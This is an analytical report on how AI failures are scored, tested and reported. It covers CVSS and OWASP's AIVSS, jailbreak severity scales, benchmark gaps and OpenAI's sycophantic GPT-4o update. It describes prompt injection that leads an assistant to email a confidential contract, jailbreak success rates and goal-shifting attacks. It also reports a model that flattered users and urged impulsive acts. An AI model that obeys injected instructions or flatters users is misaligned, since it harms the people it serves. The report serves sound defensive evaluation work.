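Analysts who disagree about a CVSS score usually agree that they are scoring a defect in a program that an attacker could exploit. CVSS scoring relies on four assumptions: there is one identifiable flaw, an exploit for it works fairly reliably, the exploit lets someone do what they have no authority to do, and the harm is a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. All four hold for the SQL injection flaw in the online shop's search box. The table shows whether each assumption holds for the assistant that emailed the contract and the chatbot that gave a patient the wrong dose.

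| Assumption | Emailed contract | Wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| One identifiable flaw | Partly: a general tendency of the model, combined with one product's permissions | Often not: nobody may be able to find what caused the answer |
| A reliable exploit | Not always: the same hidden text may work on one visit and fail on the next | There is no exploit |
| A boundary of authority crossed | Partly: the outsider has no right to the file, but the assistant does | No: the patient asked, and the model was free to answer |
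| Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | Yes, confidentiality | Not obviously: the harm is to the patient's body |

An analyst can still score the email. Suppose she decides that the attack comes over the network, needs no account, requires the user to ask for a summary, and causes a high loss of confidentiality and no other loss. If she also rates the attack simple and the damage confined to the assistant, CVSS 3.1 gives 6.5. If she instead rates the attack complex because it often fails, the score is 5.3. If she rates it simple but decides that the damage spread from the assistant to files that other software controls, the score is 7.4. She could defend any of these scores for the same stolen contract, but the first two are in the medium band and the third is in the high band.

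The wrong dose is harder to score. If an analyst finds no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, the formula gives 0. If she counts the false answer as a total loss of integrity and otherwise gives the same answers as for the email, it gives 6.5. Neither score depends on whether the patient takes the medicine or dies from it. Version 4 of CVSS lets her note a danger to human safety, but the note doesn't affect the base score.

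### Attacks that work some of the time

CVSS has only two ratings for attack complexity, but the success rate of attacks on language models varies widely. The testing company Gray Swan reports the chance that a jailbreak, a prompting method meant to get past a model's safeguards, succeeds on the first attempt. For attackers seeking help with chemical weapons, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put this chance in November 2026 at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

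These chances add up over repeated attempts, as EPSS's 30-day probabilities do over a year. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need 12 for an even chance of success against the Google model and 50 against OpenAI's. An analyst using CVSS would probably give the same answer for both models. The difference could matter a great deal, because a developer has more time to notice and suspend an account that needs 50 attempts. Attempts may not be independent, though, since a request that has failed ten times may be one the model nearly always refuses.

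### Fifty-six attacks and four scoring schemes

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested whether existing scoring schemes can distinguish between attacks on language models. They scored 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, jailbreaks, training data poisoning and model theft. They used CVSS, SSVC, OWASP's general risk rating and DREAD, an older scheme that rates factors such as damage and the number of people affected.

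Language models did the scoring. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity each rated every factor, the researchers averaged the three ratings and rounded the result, and then they reviewed the models' reasoning. For the schemes with numerical ratings, they measured spread as the standard deviation divided by the mean. For CVSS and SSVC, where the answers are categories, they used entropy,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

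where $p_k$ is the share of attacks that received answer $k$. If all 56 attacks get the answer "network" for the attacker's position, the entropy is 0 and the question does nothing to separate them. An even split between two answers gives 1.

The scores varied little from one attack to another. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that many of the factors, especially those with fixed sets of answers, as in CVSS, don't suit these attacks. More general factors separated the attacks better. The researchers argue that a jailbreak changes what a model says, often without stealing data or stopping a service, so questions about technical damage don't capture what distinguishes one jailbreak from another.

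The lack of variation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 56 attacks may have been about equally severe, and there was no independent measure of severity to check the scores against. The models may also have given similar scores to attacks that differed in severity. Feng and colleagues later found that language models tend to treat details missing from a report as the worst case, which would give vaguely described attacks similar scores.

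Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their method on nine ordinary software vulnerabilities that already had official scores. The models' CVSS answers fully matched the official ones for seven of the nine, but these records dated from 2014 to 2019, so the models could have learned the scores in training. With SSVC, at least one of the four answers differed from the official record for eight of the nine. The researchers describe the overall match as close and attribute most of the differences to changes since the original assessments. Such changes could explain disagreements about whether a flaw is still under active attack, but they are a poor explanation for disagreements about how much control an attacker gains.

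### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) extends CVSS on the premise that the same flaw does more damage in an agent that can plan, remember and use tools. In March, Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. In OWASP's example, SQL injection is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database and email the contents to a competitor.

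The assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 score, $B$. She then rates ten traits of the agent as 0 (absent), 0.5 (limited) or 1 (full). The traits are:

- acting without human approval
- access to tools
- control through natural language
- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictability
- opacity
- memory
- changing identities
- work with other agents
- self-modification

Their sum is $F$. A threat multiplier, $T$, is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. A mitigation factor, $M$, is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong. The score is

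$$\text{AIVSS} = M\left[B + (10-B)\times\frac{F}{10}\times T\right].$$

One of OWASP's worked examples is an attacker who gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The attack is difficult and does little direct damage, so $B$ is only 2.1. The ten traits add up to 6.5, and the other two factors have their default values, so the score is

$$2.1 + 7.9 \times 0.65 \times 0.97 = 7.08,$$

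which rounds to 7.1, in the high band. OWASP interprets such a large increase as a sign that the agent's powers are the main source of risk, and advises restricting the agent before patching the flaw. This is sensible advice for the office assistant too.

The example's severity band also depends on a single rating. OWASP gives the assistant a 1 for self-modification because the conversation changes its goal. But in the rubric, 1 is for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, and 0.5 is for those that can change only their own instructions or settings. A reasonable reader could therefore choose 0.5, which would make the score 6.7 and put the example in the medium band.

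The formula also compresses the differences between flaws. The ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity bands. Their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven of the ten are critical. OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so a team with these ten problems would have seven tied as the most severe. All ten examples assume weak mitigation, which makes the scores higher than many real systems would get.

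A flaw with a CVSS score of 0 in the same assistant would get 6.3, because the agent's traits add to the score even when the flaw does nothing. The mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, so partial mitigation caps it at 8.3 and strong mitigation caps it at 6.7. A company scoring its own agent can rule out a critical score by claiming partial mitigation, and a high one by claiming strong mitigation. OWASP says assessors should assume weak mitigation unless they can demonstrate validated protections. But its definition of "partial" includes protections that nobody has validated against realistic attacks, which makes a claim of partial mitigation easy to defend.

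OWASP says contributors chose 0.67 by consensus. It calls the number provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work. It also warns against averaging AIVSS scores, because the distances between them have no fixed meaning. That is good advice, but the formula itself adds and multiplies ratings that have the same limitation.

CERT/CC has published an SSVC decision tree for AIVSS, with four outcomes ranging from "Defer" to "Immediate". OWASP intends people to use the tree and the score together. A team with seven critical findings would at least know from the tree which ones to fix outside the normal schedule.

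### Developers' own scales

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) extended the company's existing severity levels to flaws that arise from using AI. Microsoft now has a separate classification for harmful content, so a stolen file and an offensive answer don't have to be rated on the same scale. The levels affect bounties as well as repairs. Microsoft's 2024 bounty program for its Copilot assistant paid only for reproducible flaws rated "Critical" or "Important", the top two levels.

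Anthropic's scale followed a dispute over a single jailbreak. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that unlocked a narrow range of cyber tasks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts that Anthropic published a draft scale when it redeployed the model on 30 June 2026. Anthropic wanted companies and governments to have consistent terms for such risks.

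Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The assessor rates how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to obtain. The sum of the four ratings determines the level.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding ratings makes sense on such a scale if each rating is roughly a logarithm, because

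$$\log a + \log b = \log(ab).$$

A jailbreak that gives ten times as much help with ten times as many tasks would then be a hundred times as serious. But a logarithm of 0 represents a quantity of 1, not 0, so a famous jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new could still get a high total. Anthropic prevents this by ending the assessment at CJS-0 if the capability gain is 0. AIVSS could use a similar rule for flaws with a CVSS score of 0.

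Capability gain also makes the rating change over time. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program. It assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been severe then. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same output would be rated CJS-0. Log4Shell still has a CVSS score of 10 because CVSS rates the damage the flaw can do, while Anthropic rates what the model adds to an attacker's abilities.

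The industry may be converging on these factors. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

The data and testing company Scale AI starts from the conversation instead. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends scoring the user's request and the model's response separately, then judging severity from both scores. It also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. The method is for cyber misuse, but it could be adapted to the wrong dose, which would be scored as a harmless request with a dangerous answer. It would probably work less well for the emailed contract, where the user's request and the summary she received may both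 look harmless.

| Scheme | What it rates | Levels | Emailed contract | Wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | A flaw in software | 0 to 10, in bands | Yes, with disputed answers | Poorly |
| AIVSS 0.8 | A flaw in an AI agent | 0 to 10, in four bands | Yes | Poorly, because it needs a CVSS score |
| Microsoft's classifications | Security flaws, with harmful content separate | "Critical", "Important" and lower levels | Yes | Perhaps, as content |
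| Anthropic's draft | Jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | No | No |
| Scale AI's method | A request and the model's answer | Two scores, read together | Poorly | Yes, if adapted |

"Critical" means different things on different scales. An AIVSS score can be "critical" mostly because of an agent's permissions, while a jailbreak is "critical" on Anthropic's scale only if it gives attackers something they lack. A regulator who set one deadline for all "critical" failures would be treating quite different problems alike.

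### Testing the new scales

Neither OWASP's specification nor Anthropic's draft reports how often independent raters agree, or whether problems with higher scores later caused more harm. In both, each example has only one set of ratings. Anthropic calls its scale an early draft and asks for criticism, so the lack of such tests is understandable. But governments shouldn't attach deadlines or suspensions to the levels until someone has done these tests.

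Agreement on severity would be fairly easy to measure. Staff from several developers, outside researchers and government testers could independently rate the same 50 jailbreaks, then repeat some of the ratings months later, as participants in Wunder and colleagues' study of CVSS did.

It would be harder to check the scores against later harm. If developers fix the highest-rated jailbreaks first, those jailbreaks may cause less harm than lower-rated ones because the scale worked. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by studying models that anyone can download, since a developer can't repair the copies people already have. Researchers would still need reports of misuse, and attackers rarely say which jailbreak they used.

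### Ambiguity and incentives

Ambiguous scoring questions will probably cause more trouble for language models than they do in software security. To rate capability gain, an assessor has to know what every other widely available model and tool can do that month. Two careful assessors could easily disagree because only one had tested a particular rival model. Publishing the comparison behind each rating, with the date and the tools tested, would let others see why the ratings differ.

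A developer has a strong reason to rate a jailbreak low if a government might suspend its model, while a competitor seeking customers has a reason to rate it high. Anthropic's draft lets an assessor raise the calculated severity level but never lower it. This stops a manager from quietly downgrading an awkward result, but a developer can still choose low ratings for the four factors. An independent assessor would be a better safeguard, especially for deciding whether a rival's model could already do the same thing.

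### Counting and patching

Counting flaws is much less useful for language models than for ordinary software. Android's developers could count memory-safety flaws because each record identified a specific mistake in the code. AI Frontiers cites research that found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in two of four frontier models. The researchers made them by combining simple public techniques. They could count each combination as a separate flaw or all of them as one weakness, and there is no agreed way to decide. A ranking like MITRE's, which depends heavily on the number of records, would mostly reflect that choice.

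Buyers can compare models by the cost of attacking them, without knowing how many jailbreaks each model has. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July, the testers could jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but not Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But these results depend on the testers' skill and methods, and can become obsolete when someone finds a new technique. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April within six hours of starting to test it.

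Jailbreaks can also be harder to fix without disrupting legitimate use. A patch for the shop's search box removes the flaw and rarely stops customers from searching. To block a jailbreak, a developer may have to make a safety classifier stricter, which also blocks some legitimate requests. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so more legitimate requests from security professionals are blocked. If a severity score triggered a three-day deadline like CISA's, a developer could meet it by making the model refuse far more requests than necessary. Some jailbreaks may also exploit a basic ability of the model that would take a long time to change, and Anthropic's draft treats this as a reason to raise the severity level.

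Deadlines make more sense for the software around a model, since a vendor can remove or restrict a component like the office assistant's mail tool within days.

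## Risks that AI tests and frameworks leave out

A severity scale doesn't help with a failure that nobody tests for. Several groups of researchers have therefore reviewed AI safety tests and company frameworks to find the risks these miss. Their counts are useful, but the apparent gaps depend heavily on which tests and list of risks the researchers started with.

### Mapping benchmark questions to the EU code

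The EU code of practice lists four systemic risks and model features that could contribute to them. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many public test questions covered each of 13 capabilities and nine tendencies from the code.

The researchers read what OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google had published about their models to see which benchmarks these companies used. They chose five of these benchmarks and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. They left out tests of coding and mathematics. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, so they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label them. On 597 questions that experts had also labelled, its agreement with the experts had a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. The table shows some of the counts, and a question can have several labels.

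| What the question tests | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 53.7% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 18.6% |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.3% |
| Offensive hacking | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 | 0.01% |
| Autonomy | 5 | Under 0.01% |
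| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

The 61.6% figure for hallucination in the paper's abstract is an average over the six benchmarks, so the 790 questions in TruthfulQA count as much as the 115,700 in MMLU.

The large numbers in the table mean less than they seem to. More than four fifths of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, because the labelling counted wrong answers to factual questions as hallucinations. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses ignorance with making things up. MMLU's test set has only about 14,000 questions, so their count must include the much larger set of training questions published with it.

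The zeros are more reliable, since a few labelling mistakes wouldn't turn them into substantial coverage. But all six benchmarks consist of written questions with set answers, and testers can't learn from such questions whether a model would copy itself to another server. They have to give the model a computer and see what it does. RepliBench, a public benchmark from 2025, has 86 tasks of this kind. The researchers' survey also lists SecureBio, a biosecurity benchmark that OpenAI and Anthropic used, but the researchers didn't include it among the six. Their selection therefore partly explains why there are almost no questions about biological weapons.

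Developers also run tests that they don't publish. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that outsiders can't use confidential tests to check whether a company has complied with the code. That is a fair point about public evidence, but it doesn't support their stronger claim that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous capabilities.

The results for the four systemic risks need even more care, because the code doesn't specify which capabilities and tendencies belong to which risk and the researchers decided this themselves. They credited loss of control with 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total. Of these, 813 were about misalignment, and most of those tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. Without the misalignment questions, only 31 remain. Harmful manipulation appears to have 88.2% coverage only because the researchers included questions about hallucination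 and bias. Just 642 questions tested manipulation, persuasion or deception directly.

Finding these gaps required a list of risks to compare the questions with. Someone who looked only at the benchmarks would have seen nearly 195,000 questions and no sign that anything was missing. This is good evidence that a taxonomy can improve safety work. But the count, like the AIR team's mapping, could miss risks outside its list, such as sycophancy, which has no separate entry in the code.

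Developers were already using these benchmarks when the code came out in July 2025, so the code can't have caused the gaps. Prandi and colleagues think the tests reflect older worries about visible failures such as bias and misinformation. Convenience probably played a part too, since a multiple-choice question takes much less work to write and mark than a simulated escape from human oversight.

### Benchmarks for known and unknown risks

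The imbalance persists across a larger set of benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and sorts them by whether people are aware of the risk and how well they understand it.

| Type of risk | Example of a test | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | A fixed set of jailbreak prompts | 170 (81%) |
| Expected but poorly understood | An automated search for new jailbreaks | 33 (16%) |
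| Documented elsewhere but overlooked in safety testing | How a model copes with data unlike its training data | 5 (2%) |
| Unforeseen | Several models interacting, to see what happens | 2 (1%) |

The 81% figure is less damning than it sounds. Benchmark designers usually have to decide in advance what counts as a failure, so benchmarks are a poor way to look for failures nobody has imagined. Once someone discovers a new failure, tests for it belong in the first row, because developers need them to make sure that old problems don't return.

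It is more worrying that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks came with a clear account of the risks they didn't cover. A buyer who sees a good score on one of the others can't easily tell which risks were left untested.

Some omissions also matter more than others. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating how often a failure would occur in real use:

$$\text{estimated frequency} = (1-\text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real requests}.$$

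One example combines the refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, with the share of each subject in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Subject | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Estimated failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
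| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The values in the last column follow from the formula. The paper's own figures, about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, don't match the formula and put the two subjects in the wrong order.

These estimates are probably too high because they assume that real requests about a subject are as harmful as the test prompts. They also ignore severity, and one bad answer about self-harm could easily be worse than a thousand unwanted sex scenes. But the second column of numbers is useful even for a risk that has no test, because subjects that often come up in real conversations are sensible places to look for missing categories. For example, Weidinger and colleagues found in *STAR* that advice and software made up much of what users complained about but very little of what red teams tried.

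### Agent benchmarks that contradict one another

A risk can have several benchmarks and still be poorly tested. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 benchmarks into ten kinds of risk. Nine benchmarks focused on risks from several agents working together, more than for any other kind. Yet these risks were among the least covered in the governance documents that the MIT AI Risk Repository team examined, and Prandi and colleagues found no questions about AI systems colluding. The results differ because one team read policies, another read test questions and the third looked at tests of agents. Any one of these results could easily be mistaken for proof that AI safety work as a whole neglects a risk, or that it doesn't.

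No benchmark focused mainly on robustness, although seven touched on it. A robustness test might check whether an agent that refuses a dangerous request still refuses when the request is reworded.

Some categories that looked well covered also had gaps. Seven benchmarks dealt mainly with an agent's memory, mostly with attackers who plant false information in it. None tested what happens when an agent condenses a long history to save space and drops a safety instruction. The office assistant, for example, might start the day with an instruction to ask before sending email and lose it by the afternoon, even if nobody attacked it.

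Li and colleagues then compared twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests, and ODCV-Bench whether it breaks rules to reach a performance target. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection. To measure how far the four rankings agreed, the researchers used Kendall's $W$. If $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks on $m$ benchmarks, $\bar{R}$ is the average of these sums and $n$ is the number of models, then without ties

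$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i-\bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}.$$

Identical rankings give 1, and four random ones give 0.25 on average. The researchers report 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results, and conclude that the choice of benchmark can reverse a verdict about which model is safer. These four models show the largest reversals (higher is less safe):

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
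|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

The strangest disagreement is between AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the two benchmarks that test the same risk. Three models gave in to every attack in AgentDojo and to none in InjecAgent. Li and colleagues explain the AgentDojo result by saying that very capable agents follow all instructions, including an attacker's. If so, these models should have followed at least some of the attacker's instructions in InjecAgent too.

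The researchers may have reversed the AgentDojo scores by mistake. They calculated them as one minus a "security" score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the subtraction would make the safest models look the most vulnerable. The consistent ranking they report across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces doesn't rule this out, because reversed scores would be just as consistent. Flipping the published AgentDojo scores would make Grok 4.20 the least safe of the 11 models on all four benchmarks. It would also raise $W$, recalculated from the published figures with a correction for ties, from about 0.19 to about 0.56, which would mean fairly substantial agreement. Until someone checks the raw results, this experiment is weak evidence that agent benchmarks produce conflicting rankings.

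### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

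Among several changes, the update rewarded the model during training when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model before it comes out, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't call this sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable results, and it released the update.

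None of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Public tests for sycophancy also existed, and *Safetywashing*, a paper by Ren, Basart and colleagues, had included one the year before. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, had a whole section against sycophancy.

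The release list probably contributed to this failure. It gave the managers numbers for what users liked but none for flattery, so the evidence against the update looked subjective. A named category for flattery might also have led the testers to ask why the tone bothered them. But a flattery test alone might not have stopped the release. OpenAI already measured hallucination and deception, but used those results mostly to track progress, not to block launches. The tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, which suggests the list reflected an existing view of what counted as a safety problem.

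OpenAI promised on 2 May to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also planned to give early versions to volunteers in some cases. When it released GPT-5 that August, it published sycophancy results. The sycophancy tests fill one gap in the list. The promise to block launches over behaviour problems could matter more, because it also covers problems that have no category yet, but outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps it when the quantitative results look good.

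### OpenAI removes persuasion and Google DeepMind adds manipulation

Nine days before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had shortened a different list. Persuasion was one of the four kinds of risk that OpenAI tracked in its first frontier safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify, a risk now has to meet five criteria:

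- There must be a plausible route to the harm.
- Someone must be able to measure the relevant capability.
- The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm must be something that people couldn't already bring about, at that scale or cost, without frontier AI.
- The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

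OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't fit these criteria but didn't say which ones it failed. It seems most likely to have failed the last criterion. If millions of conversations slowly changed how people voted, the damage could be enormous without being sudden. The criteria therefore tend to exclude gradual harms, even large ones.

If a risk must be measurable to be listed, one that nobody can measure yet may stay off the list, because companies have less reason to develop tests for risks they don't track. OpenAI deals with this by keeping a second list of "research categories" for which it is still developing tests, such as a model's ability to replicate itself, but persuasion isn't on that list either.

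Removing persuasion from the tracked risks mattered because OpenAI has to measure tracked capabilities in each new frontier model, publish findings for major releases, and have safeguards in place before it releases a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. None of these measures requires OpenAI to test how persuasive a new model is. The framework says OpenAI continues to study persuasion, so the company gave up its commitment to test for it but not necessarily its research.

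Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. OpenAI's own explanation is similar. This view is reasonable for propaganda, since no single company can stop it, but it is a weaker reason for OpenAI not to measure a capability that it is building.

The old category would probably not have caught the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The framework covers small updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and the problem with this one was that the model agreed with people too readily. Such agreement can do harm even if the model isn't good at changing people's minds.

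Google DeepMind made the opposite decision to OpenAI's later in 2025 and added harmful manipulation to its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies and found that DeepMind's was the only one to cover manipulation as well as weapons, hacking and automated AI research. OpenAI and DeepMind build similar products, so their lists of risks evidently depend on each company's judgement about which harms belong in such a document, and not only on what the models can do.

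A framework that lists more risks doesn't necessarily make stronger commitments. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework against 65 criteria from established risk management, and DeepMind's got 20% while OpenAI's got 33%. One reason is that OpenAI promises to publish its test results and DeepMind doesn't, although DeepMind tracks manipulation and OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion. The scores measure written commitments, and either company may do more than it promises. The best evidence of what the companies' decisions about tracking these risks changed would be their persuasion tests on models released before and after 2025.

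OpenAI's list seems to have followed from a change of priorities and then made that change harder to reverse. The company had decided to concentrate on sudden, extreme harms and wrote its criteria to match, so anyone there who now wants to delay a release over persuasion can't cite the framework. An outside list may partly compensate, because developers that sign the EU code have to assess harmful manipulation even if their own frameworks leave it out.

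OpenAI is changing its framework again, this time because of cybersecurity, a risk it already tracked. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the rewrite followed signs that a new model, Astra, was close to the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards, while still linking to the April 2025 framework. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* announced that the company was also working on a framework for safety during training. Persuasion is not a tracked category, so no result on a persuasion test could trigger the same response under the current framework.

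### Looking for risks that have no category

If companies keep choosing different lists of risks, it matters whether they also look for risks outside those lists. Nine of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored 0% for commitments to identify unknown risks before release, and none scored above 10%. Most companies also didn't explain why they had left out well-known risks, and only three scored above 10% for their explanations. One of the three was the Emirati company G42, whose framework the researchers' own organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write.

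OpenAI's first framework dealt with missing risks better than its successor does. It described its categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a team process to find and add new ones. The 2025 version says only that OpenAI will review the tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant. The change may matter less in practice, since OpenAI said in its account of the sycophancy case that its red teams look for new risks as well as known ones. But outsiders may not notice if a company drops a practice that isn't written into its framework.

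Meta's framework was stronger on what happens after release. It described workshops with experts to identify new threats, and it committed the company to designing new tests for any they found. But the process for adding a risk starts only once a model can enable someone to carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, so Meta might learn of a danger well before its rules required it to respond.

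OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o in ordinary conversations, although they had no category or score for it. A framework could name someone who has the authority to delay a release because of such an observation, and require the company to record its reasons if it overrules the testers and goes ahead. Those records would also show which new categories the company needs.

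## How categories decide which AI failures are reported

Outsiders learn of a known failure only if a report of it reaches a public record. A developer can mention the failure in a model's documentation, pay an outsider for finding it, issue a CVE record or notify a regulator, and journalists may cover it if people get hurt. Each route has its own definition of what counts, so a harmful failure that the developer knows well can still be missing from every public record.

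### What developers write on model cards

A model card is the documentation that a developer publishes with a model. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected all 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks or limitations, and 52,983 of those still contained the site's unfilled template. Just 9,668 cards (2%) had any real information about risk.

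The researchers used GPT-4o to extract each risk as a short phrase, and its results matched human annotation 90% of the time on a sample of 50 cards. It found 37,401 mentions of risks, most of them copied from other cards. After removing the copies, first with software and then by hand, the researchers were left with 2,863 distinct risks.

They then compared the model cards, the 967 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, and 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI. The top row of the table combines two categories, and its figure for researchers is the remainder after subtracting the other rows.

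| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxicity and technical failures | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

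Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which are part of malicious use, made up 15% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers paid them little attention. This fairly describes the developers, but the researchers' 17% for malicious use isn't far below the 22% in the incidents.

Even that difference could come partly from the labelling, because people labelled the repository's risks and GPT-4o labelled the incidents. When the team tested GPT-4o on the repository, it put 32 risks that people had classified elsewhere under malicious use, a difference of about three percentage points. If it treated incidents the same way, most of the researchers' five-point gap could disappear. The developers' gap is much larger, and GPT-4o labelled both sides of that comparison.

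News reports are also a poor guide to how often harms occur. Reporters are likely to cover a deepfake scam but may never cover a slow decline in working conditions, as the researchers acknowledge. The developers' percentages include copied text, so a few popular cards may have had a large influence on them.

### What bug bounties accept

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how 264 AI companies handle outsiders' reports of flaws. They found no public reporting channel at 96 of them, and only 48 had policies that mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some common types of AI flaws.

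| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

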